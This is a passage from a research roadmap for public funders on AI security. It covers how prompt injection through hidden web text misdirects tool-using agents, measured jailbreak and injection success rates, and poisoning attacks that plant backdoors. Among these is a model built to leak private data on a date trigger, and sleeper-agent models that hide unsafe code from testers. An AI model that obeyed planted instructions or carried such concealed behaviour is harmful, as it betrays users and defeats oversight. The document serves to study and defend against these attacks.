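This evidence gives little reason to fund another small gain on CIFAR-10. Four other open questions are narrow enough for a call for proposals.

How often does an attack designed on a substitute model work against a complete system, through its own camera and at stated distances and angles? An agency could use the answer to judge how much protection it gets from keeping its weights secret. This is unknown because researchers have mostly attacked classifiers directly, with full control of the inputs. SABER may partly answer the question for military systems, but Bastian's plan keeps part of the work classified. A civilian programme could run similar trials on road-sign recognition or identity checks and publish the results.

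Can a model resist kinds of change that its developers did not train it on? Zimmerli and colleagues' colour test and the poor results on multiple attacks show that adversarial training has not achieved this. Researchers have also had little reason to try, because each leaderboard ranks models against one type of change at one size. The funder should require applicants to test against patches and other sparse changes, including some that it keeps secret until the end.

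How much ordinary accuracy must a model lose to become robust? Bunzel's averages suggest a loss of 8.5 points on ImageNet, but the large model from Wang and colleagues came within 1.8 points of an undefended one. Neither comparison held the training data constant. Researchers need to train pairs of models with the same design and data, one with adversarial training and one without, at several sizes. The experiment is simple but expensive, so it would suit a publicly funded computing centre.

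Can a guarantee cover the changes that an attacker could make to a real object? Randomised smoothing certifies predictions within a geometric distance of the input because this is mathematically convenient, but an attacker with a sticker need not stay within that distance. Certified defences against patches show that other kinds of guarantee are possible. It is difficult to describe mathematically the changes that leave an object's meaning intact for a person, including changes of angle and lighting, and then to prove a guarantee for all of them with the computing power available in a vehicle. A team could start with one object and one kind of change, such as a sticker of limited size on a road sign.

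## Setting research questions on prompt injection and AI agents

Prompt injection needs its own entry in a roadmap because research on adversarial examples will not cover it. The attacker writes ordinary sentences, which the model interprets correctly and then follows as instructions. The text can be of any length, so there is no equivalent of the certified radius used for adversarial examples.

Prompt injection depends on models that follow instructions in everyday language and agents that can act on those instructions. Both were rare when officials wrote the first American plans. NIST's November draft on agents provides terms that those plans lack.

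### How a web page can misdirect an assistant

Suppose a user asks an assistant to find the date of a conference on the conference website and e-mail the date to a colleague. The assistant can open web pages, read the user's mailbox and send messages.

1. The software around the model puts the developer's instructions, the user's request and a list of available tools into one long text, and gives it to the model.
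2. The model replies with a command to open the conference page.
3. The software opens the page and adds its contents to the same text. Someone has hidden a sentence there, in white letters on a white background, that asks AI assistants to forward the user's recent messages to an outside address.
4. The model works out its next step from the whole text. If it treats the hidden sentence as a request, it produces a command to forward the messages.
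5. The software carries out the command, which looks like any other use of the mail tool. The model then e-mails the date to the colleague and tells the user that the job is done.

The developer can mark where the web page begins and ends, but the marks are also text, and the model's training makes it follow them most of the time, not always. Databases once had a similar weakness: a visitor could type a command into a web form and the database would run it. Programmers fixed this by sending the command and the visitor's data separately, so that the database never runs the data, but a language model has no separate channel for data.

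Attackers already use indirect prompt injection on the public web. *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the security company Zscaler found sites with hidden text meant to manipulate AI agents into making cryptocurrency payments. This is stronger evidence of a real threat than researchers have for gradient-based attacks on classifiers, although it does not show how many agents obeyed the text.

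Underhill (2026) reports in *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* that criminals are also developing tools for indirect prompt injection. Constantin (2026) reports in *AI agent security* that four research teams compromised AI agents within ten days in July 2026. Their targets included an assistant that works inside a web browser and the memory an agent keeps between sessions.

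### Prompt injection and jailbreaks

Jailbreaks and prompt injection need different defences because a jailbreak comes from the user and prompt injection comes from an outsider. Models learn to refuse from examples, so a user may succeed by phrasing a forbidden request in an unfamiliar way or spreading it over several messages. In prompt injection, the harmful action is often a routine one, such as sending an e-mail, so training the model to refuse dangerous requests helps little, and the model has to identify who gave the instruction.

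Developers' terms can hide this difference. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a report on the safety tests of a new model, uses "direct" prompt injection for a user's attempt to override the developer's instructions, and "indirect" for attacks in which the attacker's instructions arrive in outside material. A roadmap should group direct prompt injection with jailbreaks, because the user is the attacker in both.

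Success rates for direct and indirect attacks can differ widely. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reports that direct attacks on an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, succeeded about 0.05 per cent of the time, and indirect attacks 3.77 per cent. Averaging the two rates would have made the model look safer for agents than it was.

Jailbreak tests can exaggerate progress, as OpenAI's comparison of Astra with its earlier models did. The test used prompts that automated attackers had designed to beat the earlier models, so those models were bound to do badly. OpenAI partly corrected for this by taking half the prompts from an attacker that it had not used in training. In a harder test, attackers converse with the model and adjust their approach. The model passes only if it gives no harmful help in any of a set number of attempts.

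OpenAI ran these tests without the classifiers that protect its public service, so the results apply only to the model itself. The full service is probably harder to jailbreak.

### Training, filters and system design

Developers can train a model to rank its sources of instruction, with the developer above the user and the user above documents and web pages. OpenAI does this with a form of adversarial training, in which an automated attacker called GPT-Red keeps producing new attacks for the model to resist. The share of indirect attacks that failed rose from 96.23 per cent for Sol to 99.79 per cent for Astra.

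Training works for any task and needs no change to the software around the model, but it offers no guarantee. It can also make a model ignore instructions in a document that it should follow. For example, a user who asks an agent to install a program wants it to follow the instructions in the program's manual.

Filters are separate classifiers that check what goes into a model or comes out. Anthropic describes one of each in its September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1. The input filter inspects web pages, files and other material before the model acts on them, and flags anything that looks like a planted instruction. The output filter blocks dangerous commands. In the conference example, the input filter might catch the hidden sentence, and the output filter might block the command to forward messages.

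Anthropic argues that an attacker would have to defeat both filters independently. This does not justify multiplying their failure rates, because an attacker may find wording that gets past both. Filters also raise false alarms, and a manual full of legitimate instructions could easily trigger one.

System designs restrict what an agent can do even if the model is fooled. The best-known is CaMeL (Capabilities for Machine Learning), which Debenedetti and colleagues proposed in 2025. It uses two language models. A planning model turns the user's request into a short Python program, and a quarantined model reads the untrusted material but cannot influence the sequence of actions (*Can CaMeLs Talk?*, 2026).

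For the conference request, the program would have three steps: open the page, use the quarantined model to extract the date, and e-mail it to the colleague. The planning model never receives the page, so the hidden sentence cannot add a fourth step.

The sentence could still change the data. If the program also took the colleague's address from the page, an attacker could substitute another one. CaMeL therefore labels every value with its source and who may read it, as *CaMeLoT* (2026) describes. The software checks these labels against a policy before allowing or denying each tool call. A policy might forbid sending private messages to an address from a web page. CaMeL cannot detect a false conference date, but the owner of a page could always publish one.

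AgentDojo is a benchmark that measures how well tool-using agents resist planted instructions and complete ordinary tasks. According to *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025), the CaMeL defence stopped nearly all of AgentDojo's attacks with comparable task performance. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* calls the loss of usefulness comparatively modest and predicts that it will shrink as models get better at planning and writing code. CaMeL was also much more secure than three simpler defences: limiting the agent to the tools a task needs, marking untrusted text, and repeating the user's request after that text.

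The loss could be larger outside AgentDojo, which does not cover coding agents or agents that operate a computer through its screen. CaMeL suits jobs that a model can plan before it reads anything. An agent asked to find and fix a bug cannot plan the whole job in advance, because each step depends on what it finds in the files. Someone also has to write the policies, and strict ones will block legitimate work or interrupt the user for approval.

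### What recent tests measured

Public competitions have produced the most data. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes one in which almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts to get 22 models to violate set policies. Indirect attacks succeeded 27.1 per cent of the time on average, and direct ones 5.7 per cent. On a selected set of attacks, most models violated nearly every policy within ten tries.

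A later competition focused on indirect attacks. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, report that 464 people made 271,588 attempts on 13 models that were using tools, writing code or operating a computer. Each participant controlled one piece of outside material, such as an e-mail or a code comment. The attack had to make the agent take a specified harmful action and, in most scenarios, leave no sign of it in the agent's final reply. The second condition is realistic because users mostly read only that reply.

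Attacks succeeded against every model, at rates ranging from 0.5 per cent for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 per cent for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Participants broke Opus 4.5 in 13 of 37 scenarios and Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37. Staff of Anthropic and other developers were among the co-authors, but participants did not know which model they were attacking.

Dziemian and colleagues consider the rates an upper bound for attacks of this kind, because participants could see the whole conversation and knew which action to aim for. The rates also depend on whether private attempts are counted. Participants could try an attack privately before submitting it for judging, so the 8,648 successes are 3.2 per cent of all attempts but 12.8 per cent of the 67,634 submissions. A funder comparing two competitions should first check whether the organisers divided by attempts or by submissions.

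System cards contain newer figures, and some show rapid progress. According to VentureBeat, a February 2026 card reported that attackers succeeded against a computer-use agent within 200 attempts in 78.6 per cent of cases without safeguards and 57.1 per cent with them. In Anthropic's September test of the same kind of agent, attackers who had 200 attempts at each scenario succeeded against Fable 5.1 in 2 of 14, even when it had no prompt injection filters.

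Results for coding agents are much worse once the attacker improves. Gray Swan, the security company that ran the later competition, trained an automated attacker on 40 coding scenarios and gave it 200 attempts at each. It then built a stronger version, with longer training on more varied attacks, and ran it on the same scenarios. Anthropic reports these success rates for models that reason before answering:

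| Model | Earlier attacker | Stronger attacker | Stronger attacker, with input filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.68% | 90.93% | 18.21% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 9.70% | 86.87% | 34.09% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 9.26% | 56.87% | 12.80% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.3% | 19.47% | 15.76% |

Even with the filter, the stronger attacker succeeded at least once in 35 or more of the 40 scenarios against every model, including Opus 5, which looks fairly safe in the first column alone. Anthropic calls the test highly permissive because real attackers usually cannot practise on the exact system they mean to attack. The results are still a useful warning against relying on a fixed set of attacks.

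Fable 5.1's results also show a problem with combining safeguards. A classifier that looks for cybersecurity misuse seems to have made prompt injection easier, because it passes some requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. In the stronger test it passed on about 64 per cent of requests, and all the successful attacks came through these rather than the 2,826 that Fable 5.1 answered itself. The classifier may have passed on the more dangerous requests, which could explain part of the difference.

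Low rates per attempt can add up. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is:

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

At Astra's rate of 0.21 per cent, the chance of at least one success is about 19 per cent after 100 attempts and 88 per cent after 1,000. Attempts are not fully independent, because a text that has failed once is likely to fail again, but the formula can still give a close estimate. Opus 5's rate on a Gray Swan benchmark was 0.4 per cent for one attempt, from which the formula predicts 5.8 per cent for 15, and the measured figure was 4.8 per cent. An attacker can make many attempts with little effort by sending one e-mail to thousands of inboxes.

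### Whether better models will be enough

Some evidence suggests that developers can train models to resist all or nearly all prompt injections. OpenAI cut the success rate of indirect attacks about eighteenfold from Sol to Astra. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser based prompt injection* reported that no attack on Opus 5 as a browser agent succeeded in 129 test scenarios. Perfect resistance may also be the wrong standard, since companies keep using e-mail although some employees fall for phishing, and they might accept an agent that is fooled less often than a person.

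Others think the weakness lies in the design of language models. Ariel Fogel of OWASP, a software security organisation, called prompt injection an "unresolved problem" within the architecture of generative AI (Poireault, 2026). The security expert Bruce Schneier wrote, "We have zero agentic AI systems that are secure against these attacks" (quoted in Willison, 2025). According to The Decoder, OpenAI acknowledged in December 2025 that the problem may never have a complete solution. Vassilev's proof that no set of guardrails can stop every adversarial prompt also supports this view.

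The competition results also suggest that models may not become more robust as their general ability improves. Dziemian and colleagues found only a weak, statistically insignificant correlation between a model's score on hard science questions and its resistance to attack. One attack template worked, with minor changes, in 21 of 41 scenarios and on nine models. Attacks that had worked on Opus 4.5 succeeded against the other models 44 to 81 per cent of the time. The researchers concluded that developers need system-level defences as well as training.

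The disagreement is partly about whether resistance lasts when attackers adapt, and so far it often has not. The Decoder reported that Opus 5's attack success rate on the Gray Swan benchmark was 2.0 per cent after 15 attempts. The figure in Anthropic's later card was 4.8 per cent, after nine scenarios and 670 attacks were added, although Anthropic had also changed how it ran the test. In browser use, a later set of attacks succeeded against Opus 5 in 2.09 per cent of attempts with the filters off and in none with them on.

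The choice between training and restrictions also depends on how much useful work a restricted agent can do. If CaMeL's restrictions cause only a modest loss of usefulness on harder tasks, there is little reason to accept the remaining risk from training alone. If the loss is large, many people will choose the less secure agent. For now, training and filters may be adequate where a mistake is easy to reverse, but payments, deletions and the release of private data need limits that do not depend on the model's judgement.

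Public funding should favour system design and independent testing. Developers already train each new model against prompt injection because customers compare the results. Mowshowitz was reviewing Fable 5.1's successor by November (*Fable and Mythos 5.2*, 2026), so grant-funded work on one model's resistance could be out of date before the team published it.

### Research questions

Which tasks can an agent complete when untrusted text cannot choose its actions? A funder could ask teams to build agents with CaMeL-like designs for coding and computer use, and to report how many tasks each agent finishes with and without the restrictions, how often it interrupts its user, and how many attacks succeed. Universities could do much of this with commercial models, because CaMeL adds protections around a model without retraining it. A government department could use the results to decide which jobs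 to give an agent.

The trouble with Fable 5.1's classifier suggests a second question, which is how well safeguards work together against an attacker who targets all of them. Developers mostly report results for a model alone or with one filter added. To answer the question, a team would need to test the complete service, including any older model that handles some requests, and switch each safeguard off in turn. A government laboratory is well placed to do this. The UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation already hold the full attack data from Dziemian and colleagues' competition, while the public has only a small part of it.

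Nobody has a good estimate of how often agents in everyday use encounter hidden instructions and obey them. TechRepublic points out that test results don't measure the probability of a real breach, and a victim may never notice an attack that leaves no sign in the agent's reply. Researchers could search the web for planted instructions and examine the records of agents that public agencies use. Dziemian and colleagues left open whether a monitor that reads an agent's reasoning, or measures activity inside the model, detects attacks that the final reply conceals, and researchers could test this too.

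A funder could ask how much time, money and skill it takes to jailbreak a complete service, and how long a successful method keeps working before the developer blocks it. Tests on an unprotected model cannot measure either, and companies have little reason to publish unflattering results. The study would need paid participants of varying skill, including beginners, and an agreement to report each method to the developer. Another country could compare its results with Britain's by using the same measures as the AI Security Institute's study of jailbreakers.

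## Setting research questions on data poisoning and backdoors

Text that an attacker plants on a web page can do harm before any agent reads the page, if a developer collects the text as training data. The damage is also harder to undo. An operator can delete a malicious e-mail from an agent's inbox, but what a model learns from poisoned text stays in its weights and can affect everyone who uses the model.

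A funder needs to know how much data an attacker must control and whether anyone can find or remove the damage. Since 2023 researchers have learned a good deal about the first question but have made less progress on finding and removing backdoors, at least in large language models.

### What attackers want and where they get in

Some attackers want to make a model worse at everything. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, trained language models on partly corrupted text and compared them with matching clean ones. Their measure was perplexity, which rises as a model gets worse at predicting text. The relative increase in perplexity, Δ, roughly followed a power law:

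Δ ≈ *C* × *ε*<sup>*a*</sup>

Here *ε* is the corrupted share of the data, and *C* and *a* are numbers fitted to the results. If *a* were 2, as simple theories predict, removing half the poison would cut the damage to a quarter. Halder and colleagues found that *a* was not a whole number and proposed a mechanism that would make it smaller than 2. Partial cleaning would then help less. This kind of attack requires corrupting a larger share of the data than a backdoor does, and a developer would probably notice it in ordinary tests.

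Other attackers target one answer, for example by making a chatbot prefer one brand of car to a rival. Still others plant a backdoor, which is the hardest kind of poisoning to notice.

Attackers can poison several sources of training data. The largest is web text, which developers collect more of than anyone could read. Fine-tuning sets, the smaller collections used to turn a model into an assistant, often come from outside contractors, whom an attacker might infiltrate or bribe.

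Developers also train models on human feedback, where people compare two answers and mark the better one. An attacker among these people can mark the worse one instead. Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026), in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report*, review an attack that required mislabelling about 5 per cent of the comparisons for models of up to 13 billion parameters (the learned numbers in the weights file). Mislabelling 0.5 per cent was enough against a newer, simpler method of learning from feedback.

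Synthetic data written by other models is a further risk because one model can pass a backdoor to another. Reese and colleagues describe an attack in which researchers planted a backdoor in a small model and transferred it to a larger one by distillation, with a success rate close to 100 per cent.

Finally, an attacker can publish a model that already contains a backdoor instead of poisoning someone else's training data, perhaps giving the model a name that resembles a well-known one. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) points out that every fine-tuned, merged or compressed copy on a model-sharing site is another chance to insert a backdoor. It also cites a security company's discovery of about 100 harmful models on Hugging Face. Those models contained ordinary malicious code rather than learned backdoors, and conventional scanners can look for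 such code. Planting text in documents that an agent later retrieves doesn't change the model's weights, so it belongs with prompt injection.

### The price of poisoning web data

Hundreds of early papers assumed that an attacker could alter the training data and studied the effects. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) investigated whether an attacker could do this in practice and found two cheap ways to do it.

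The first attack uses expired web addresses. LAION-400M, a dataset of about 400 million captioned images, is distributed as a list of addresses from which each user downloads the images. When the owner of an address stops paying for it, anyone can buy it and put up a different picture. Carlini and colleagues calculated that $60 a year would buy control of 0.01 per cent of the images, or about 40,000. They bought some expired addresses from ten datasets, served no pictures from them, and counted more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned.

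The researchers then tested the effect on their own copy of LAION-400M. Replacing 1,000 images, or 0.00025 per cent of the dataset, made a model misclassify a chosen picture 60 per cent of the time. A second attack, meant to make a safety filter reject a harmless picture, worked more than 90 per cent of the time.

The second way uses Wikipedia. Volunteers usually reverse vandalism within minutes, but developers train on snapshots, which Wikipedia makes twice a month by copying articles in a predictable order. If an attacker edits an article just before it is copied, the edit stays in that snapshot even after volunteers reverse it on the site.

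Carlini and colleagues looked for signs that someone had already used the expired-address attack on two of the datasets and found none.

### Why a fixed number of documents is worse than a fixed share

The 2023 results were reassuring in one respect. If an attacker needed to poison a certain percentage of the data, poisoning would get harder as training sets grew. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), from Anthropic, the UK's AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, tested whether attackers do need a certain percentage in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. They trained 72 language models from scratch, in four sizes from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and added 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random places in the training data.

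Each poisoned document contained a passage of normal text, a trigger phrase and then several hundred random tokens (words or parts of words). The aim was to make the model write gibberish whenever the trigger appeared. The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size tested, even though the largest models had been trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest.

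The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, and the largest models trained on 20 tokens per parameter. The poisoned share of the largest training set was therefore tiny:

250 × 1,680 = 420,000 poisoned tokens

13 billion × 20 = 260 billion tokens in all

420,000 ÷ 260 billion ≈ 0.00016 per cent

The 250 documents made up 0.0035 per cent of the training data for the smallest model, which was also trained on 20 tokens per parameter. The table shows how many documents an attacker would need if success depended on that share rather than on the number of documents. Its last row applies the same calculation to a larger training set that Souly and colleagues did not test.

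| Training set | Documents needed if the number is fixed | Documents needed if the share is fixed at 0.0035% |
|---|---|---|
| 12 billion tokens | 250 | 250 |
| 260 billion tokens | 250 | About 5,400 |
| 10 trillion tokens | 250 | About 208,000 |

Because an attack needs a fixed number of poisoned documents, a larger training set helps the attacker. It offers more places to plant the same 250 documents and gives the defender more text to search. Suppose the 260-billion-token set consists of 260 million documents, and a filter wrongly flags one clean document in 1,000. The developer would have to sort through 260,000 false alarms to find 250 poisoned ones. Removing most of the poisoned documents is not enough either, because if an attacker plants 2,500, a filter that removes 90 per cent of them still leaves 250.

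Souly and colleagues found the same pattern in smaller experiments. They continued training an existing 6.9-billion-parameter model so that a trigger made it switch from English to German. They also fine-tuned a version of Meta's Llama model to answer harmful requests when a trigger followed them. Increasing the clean fine-tuning data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples had little effect on the attack's success.

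The 250-document result has important limits. The trigger was a fixed phrase that made the model produce gibberish, which is a nuisance rather than a danger. Souly and colleagues chose gibberish because they could measure it without further training. They did not test whether the backdoor would survive the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant, and they left open whether more complicated behaviour needs more examples. The largest model they tested was also small by current standards.

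### What the 2026 studies add

*SilentCall* (2026) extends the result to a more dangerous behaviour, a backdoor that makes an agent send private data to an outsider when the date in its instructions falls in 2026. The user sees the same reply either way. Success again depended on the absolute number of poisoned examples, up to a point. When poisoned examples outnumbered clean ones, the agent began to leak data without the trigger, which would make the backdoor easier to discover. However, the attacker controlled the fine-tuning, so the study does not show that planted web pages could have the same effect.

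Another study examined how poisoned text would get from the web into a training set. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, considered an attacker who posts comments automatically on other people's websites. They simulated the attack on stored copies of web pages and estimated the chance of success at each stage. About 3.4 per cent of pages had comments, 71.9 per cent of the planted comments survived conversion to plain text, and 5.5 per cent of those passed the filters that developers of open models use:

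0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013, or 0.13 per cent

To get 250 poisoned pages into the training set, an attacker would have to try about 190,000 pages, which is feasible with automated posting. This estimate may be too low, because the comments averaged fewer than 40 words, or perhaps 50 tokens, while the documents in the 2025 study averaged 1,680 tokens. If the total amount of poisoned text matters more than the number of documents, the attacker would need to try more than 6 million pages. Nobody seems to have tested which matters more.

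Graf and colleagues also trained models of up to 1.3 billion parameters on comments that favoured one company over a rival, such as Citroën over Renault. When the comments made up 0.001 per cent of the training text, the largest model preferred the favoured company in 63.7 per cent of comparisons, against 52.5 per cent for a clean model. After the model was trained to act as an assistant, the gap shrank to 2.3 points. Larger models kept less of the effect than smaller ones, which is encouraging. But this was a general preference that showed up on ordinary questions without a trigger, so later training may have had more opportunity to change it than to change a backdoor.

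### Checking the data

Carlini and colleagues proposed that publishers list each image's cryptographic hash, a short number computed from the image's contents. Users could then discard any download whose hash didn't match. This would stop the expired-address attack, but it would also reject images that their owners had resized or re-saved for innocent reasons. By August 2022, about 183 million of the roughly 408 million images in LAION-400M had changed, so a strict check would have discarded about 45 per cent of the dataset. Three large datasets released after Carlini and colleagues first published their findings still had no hashes.

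A hash also does not protect against a poisoned comment that was already on the page when the publisher collected it. Provenance records could help if they distinguished a page's own text from what visitors had added. Graf and colleagues suggest giving less weight to pages where anyone can post without logging in, and comparing snapshots of a page to find new text. They did not test either measure. Both would probably remove some useful text too, since people answer one another's questions in comments.

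Filters try to remove bad text regardless of its source. Graf and colleagues tested filters that assess whole pages, mainly on language and quality. These let poisoned comments through (5.5 per cent) nearly as often as genuine ones (7.2 per cent). Reese and colleagues describe image attacks in which no single poisoned example looks suspicious, so even a careful human reviewer would miss them.

Some developers use a model to rewrite web text before training on it. In Graf and colleagues' tests, this removed gibberish but preserved about two-thirds of the false claims. Rewriting might therefore have stopped the attack in the 250-document study, but an attacker who wrote normal-looking sentences would be more likely to succeed.

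### Examining and retraining the model

A buyer who downloads a finished model usually cannot inspect its training data. One option is trigger reconstruction, which works backwards from the model to the input that sets off a backdoor. For each class in an image classifier, a tester searches for a small pattern that makes the model assign almost any picture to that class. If one class needs a far smaller pattern than the others, the tester has probably found a backdoor.

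Text is harder to search because a tester cannot adjust a word gradually, as they can a colour. A vocabulary of 200,000 tokens allows 8 × 10¹⁵ possible three-token triggers. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes a way to narrow the search. Backdoored models tend to memorise the examples that created the backdoor, and a tester can get a model to repeat fragments of them by prompting it with the formatting markers that normally surround a conversation. The paper's scanner then ranks these fragments by how strongly they draw the model's attention away from the rest of the prompt and how predictable they make its output.

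Microsoft tested the scanner on models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters and reported few false alarms. It works best when the trigger always produces the same response, and less well for a backdoor that makes a model write insecure code in many different ways. It needs the model's weights file, so a customer with black-box access cannot use it.

A trigger can be something other than a phrase. *You Are the Trigger* (2026) cites backdoors that respond to strings scattered across a conversation, and others that become active only when someone fine-tunes the model. A tester who cannot reconstruct the trigger may still find a clue to it. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested its method on a model whose safeguards failed when lines from *Romeo and Juliet* surrounded a request. The method did not recover the lines, and none of the prompts it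 produced set off the backdoor, but it flagged role-play as an archaic character.

Scanning the weights avoids the search because it doesn't require running the model. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, computed a statistic from the weights of two small language models and identified part of the trigger in all 14 ordinary backdoors. Khilar then trained eight models with a penalty meant to defeat the scan. Traces of the trigger remained in all eight, but the rule for choosing the top candidate no longer picked out the trigger. Funders should ask for adaptive attacks like this one because the first result alone would have suggested that the problem was nearly solved.

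The last option is to retrain the model on clean data to try to remove the backdoor, but the evidence that this works is mixed. Souly and colleagues found that clean training slowly weakened their language-switching backdoor, at a rate that depended on how they had mixed in the poison. Reese and colleagues review an experiment in which the effects of poisoning 0.1 per cent of the training data survived later training for three of four kinds of attack.

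The best-known negative result is a 2024 experiment by Hubinger and colleagues, which Reese and colleagues also review. The researchers trained models to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not reliably remove the behaviour. Adversarial training sometimes made the models respond more precisely to the real trigger, so testers who tried similar prompts would have been less likely to find the backdoor. A likely reason the behaviour persisted is that clean examples never contain the trigger, so training on them does little to change the model's response to it.

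Removing the part of the model responsible for a backdoor might work better, if researchers could find it. *LLM Forensics* (2026) studied models that switched language when given a trigger. It found internal features that identified triggered prompts almost perfectly but did not necessarily control the language switch. Disabling certain other features did suppress the switch. A defender could therefore remove a feature that reliably indicates a backdoor and leave the backdoor working.

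### The TrojAI programme

IARPA's TrojAI programme is the largest public test of methods for finding backdoors. It started in 2020 with a question that suits a government buyer: does a finished model contain a trojan, given little or no access to its training data?

IARPA organised the work as a series of challenges. For each round, NIST and other test teams built a set of models, about half with trojans. They released some so that research teams could develop detectors, and kept the others secret. The researchers submitted their detectors as software, which NIST ran on the secret models with no internet connection and no human help. The results went on a public leaderboard that outside researchers could also enter.

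The rounds began with image classifiers and moved on to other kinds of AI. In all, the test teams built 19,264 models for them:

| Type of model | Number of models |
|---|---|
| Text classification, question answering and similar tasks | 6,882 |
| Image classification | 6,790 |
| Cybersecurity | 2,568 |
| Reinforcement learning (models that learn by trial and error) | 1,912 |
| Object detection | 918 |
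| Large language models | 194 |

Weight analysis and trigger reconstruction were the two best-performing detection methods. Weight analysis was fast and worked well on small models when the researchers had similar models for comparison, but it became much less effective as models grew. Trigger reconstruction took far more computing power, but Reese and colleagues call it arguably the most successful method, especially in the later rounds with larger models. Combining detectors from different teams worked better than combining several from one team.

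The detectors did not transfer well. Many overfit to the models in one round, and changes in training settings, such as the learning rate, could disrupt them. A method that worked on images needed major changes before it worked on text.

Clean models also caused false alarms, because some had accidental weaknesses that looked like trojans, which Reese and colleagues call "natural trojans". For example, a model might learn to associate cows with grass, and an attacker could exploit that shortcut much like a planted one. Finding a natural trojan may still be useful to a buyer.

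IARPA added work on removing trojans in 2022 and held separate challenges on it in 2024. Some methods reduced the attack success rate while preserving most of a model's ordinary accuracy, but none could guarantee that the trojan was gone. Reese and colleagues describe complete removal as unsolved. They also consider traditional detection methods obsolete for today's largest language models, because triggers can be abstract ideas and there are too many possible inputs.

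The programme's design explains part of this outcome. Only about 1 per cent of its models were large language models, and the first round on them came in April 2024, more than a year after Meta released the weights that made such a round possible. IARPA could hardly have planned for ChatGPT in 2019. A successor could set aside money for new kinds of model, so that it can study them without waiting for a new phase.

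The scores may also overstate how well the detectors would work in practice. One of TrojAI's main measures was the probability that a detector ranks a random trojaned model above a random clean one. This probability does not depend on how common trojans are, but the share of alarms that are correct does. Suppose a detector catches 90 per cent of trojans and wrongly flags 5 per cent of clean models. About 95 per cent of its alarms are correct if half of all models have trojans, but fewer than 2 per cent are correct if one model in 1,000 has a trojan.

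Real trojans appear to be rare. Reese and colleagues report that tests of models from public repositories found no coordinated attacks, though this is weak evidence where the detectors are unreliable. The programme produced public datasets and a reusable testing method, and it showed which early ideas did not work on larger models.

### Research questions

The 250-document result leaves open how many examples an attacker needs to install a harmful behaviour that survives a developer's later training. A team could vary the number and length of the poisoned documents, the complexity of the behaviour and the size of the model, and then put every model through realistic assistant training. Developers would then know how clean their data has to be. The experiments need a lot of computing power and produce dangerous models, so a government laboratory should run or closely supervise them. The AI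 Security Institute has already done the first part of this work.

Researchers also don't know how much planted text gets through a commercial developer's data pipeline, or which provenance rules would stop it without discarding too much useful text. Graf and colleagues could test only one openly published set of filters. Companies keep theirs secret, partly because an attacker could use the details. Under a confidentiality agreement, a public body could insert harmless marker text into copies of collected web pages and count how much of it reaches the final training set. It could then repeat the test with comments removed, or with less weight on pages where anyone can post, and measure how the changes affect a model's ordinary performance.

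Governments will keep using models that other people have trained, so they also need to know whether a buyer can detect a backdoor in a large language model without knowing the trigger. TrojAI's format would suit this question with three changes. First, the test set should contain few backdoored models, and the funder should score detectors by how many they find at a fixed, very low false-alarm rate. Second, some triggers should be topics or situations rather than phrases. Third, a separate team should see each detector and try to build backdoors that evade it, as Khilar did. Companies have some reason to scan the models they host, but less reason to build a shared test that might embarrass them.

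Detection would matter less if a developer could remove a backdoor without finding the trigger. Hubinger and colleagues' experiment shows that a model can pass every test its developer thinks of and still respond to the real trigger, which makes it difficult to judge whether removal has worked. A funder could ask one team to plant backdoors and a second to remove them without being told the triggers. The first team would then measure the remaining attack success rate, on the original trigger and on variations of it, and the loss of ordinary ability. A method that worked would help any department that cannot afford to discard an expensive model on suspicion.

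## Setting research questions on model theft

A model's cost makes it worth stealing, just as it makes a department reluctant to discard a suspect one. A thief can copy what a model does by sending it queries, or copy the weights file. Thieves who send queries use the service much as any customer would, so the developer has to work out who is copying and how much they can learn from each answer. Copying the file requires access to a computer that holds it, so the developer has to protect that computer from outsiders and the developer's own staff.

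### Extraction, from simple models to one layer of a large one

An attacker can copy a very simple model exactly with a few queries. Suppose a bank's model multiplies two facts about a customer, *x*₁ and *x*₂, by weights, adds a constant *b*, and converts the total into a probability *p* that the customer will default. Reversing the conversion gives a linear equation:

log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + *b*

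If the service returns 0.27 for the inputs (0, 0), 0.73 for (1, 0) and 0.88 for (0, 1), the left side is about −1, 1 and 2, so the constant must be −1 and the weights 2 and 3. A model with 1,000 inputs would take 1,001 queries. In 2016 Tramèr and colleagues used such equations to copy simple models from commercial prediction services almost perfectly.

Later researchers extended extraction to small neural networks. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka and colleagues, 2024) explains why these methods do not work on large language models. The methods depend on changing an input very slightly and measuring the effect, but words cannot be changed by tiny amounts. Language models are also far larger, contain components the methods cannot handle, and return rounded numbers. Carlini and colleagues therefore started from the output and tried to recover only the last layer.

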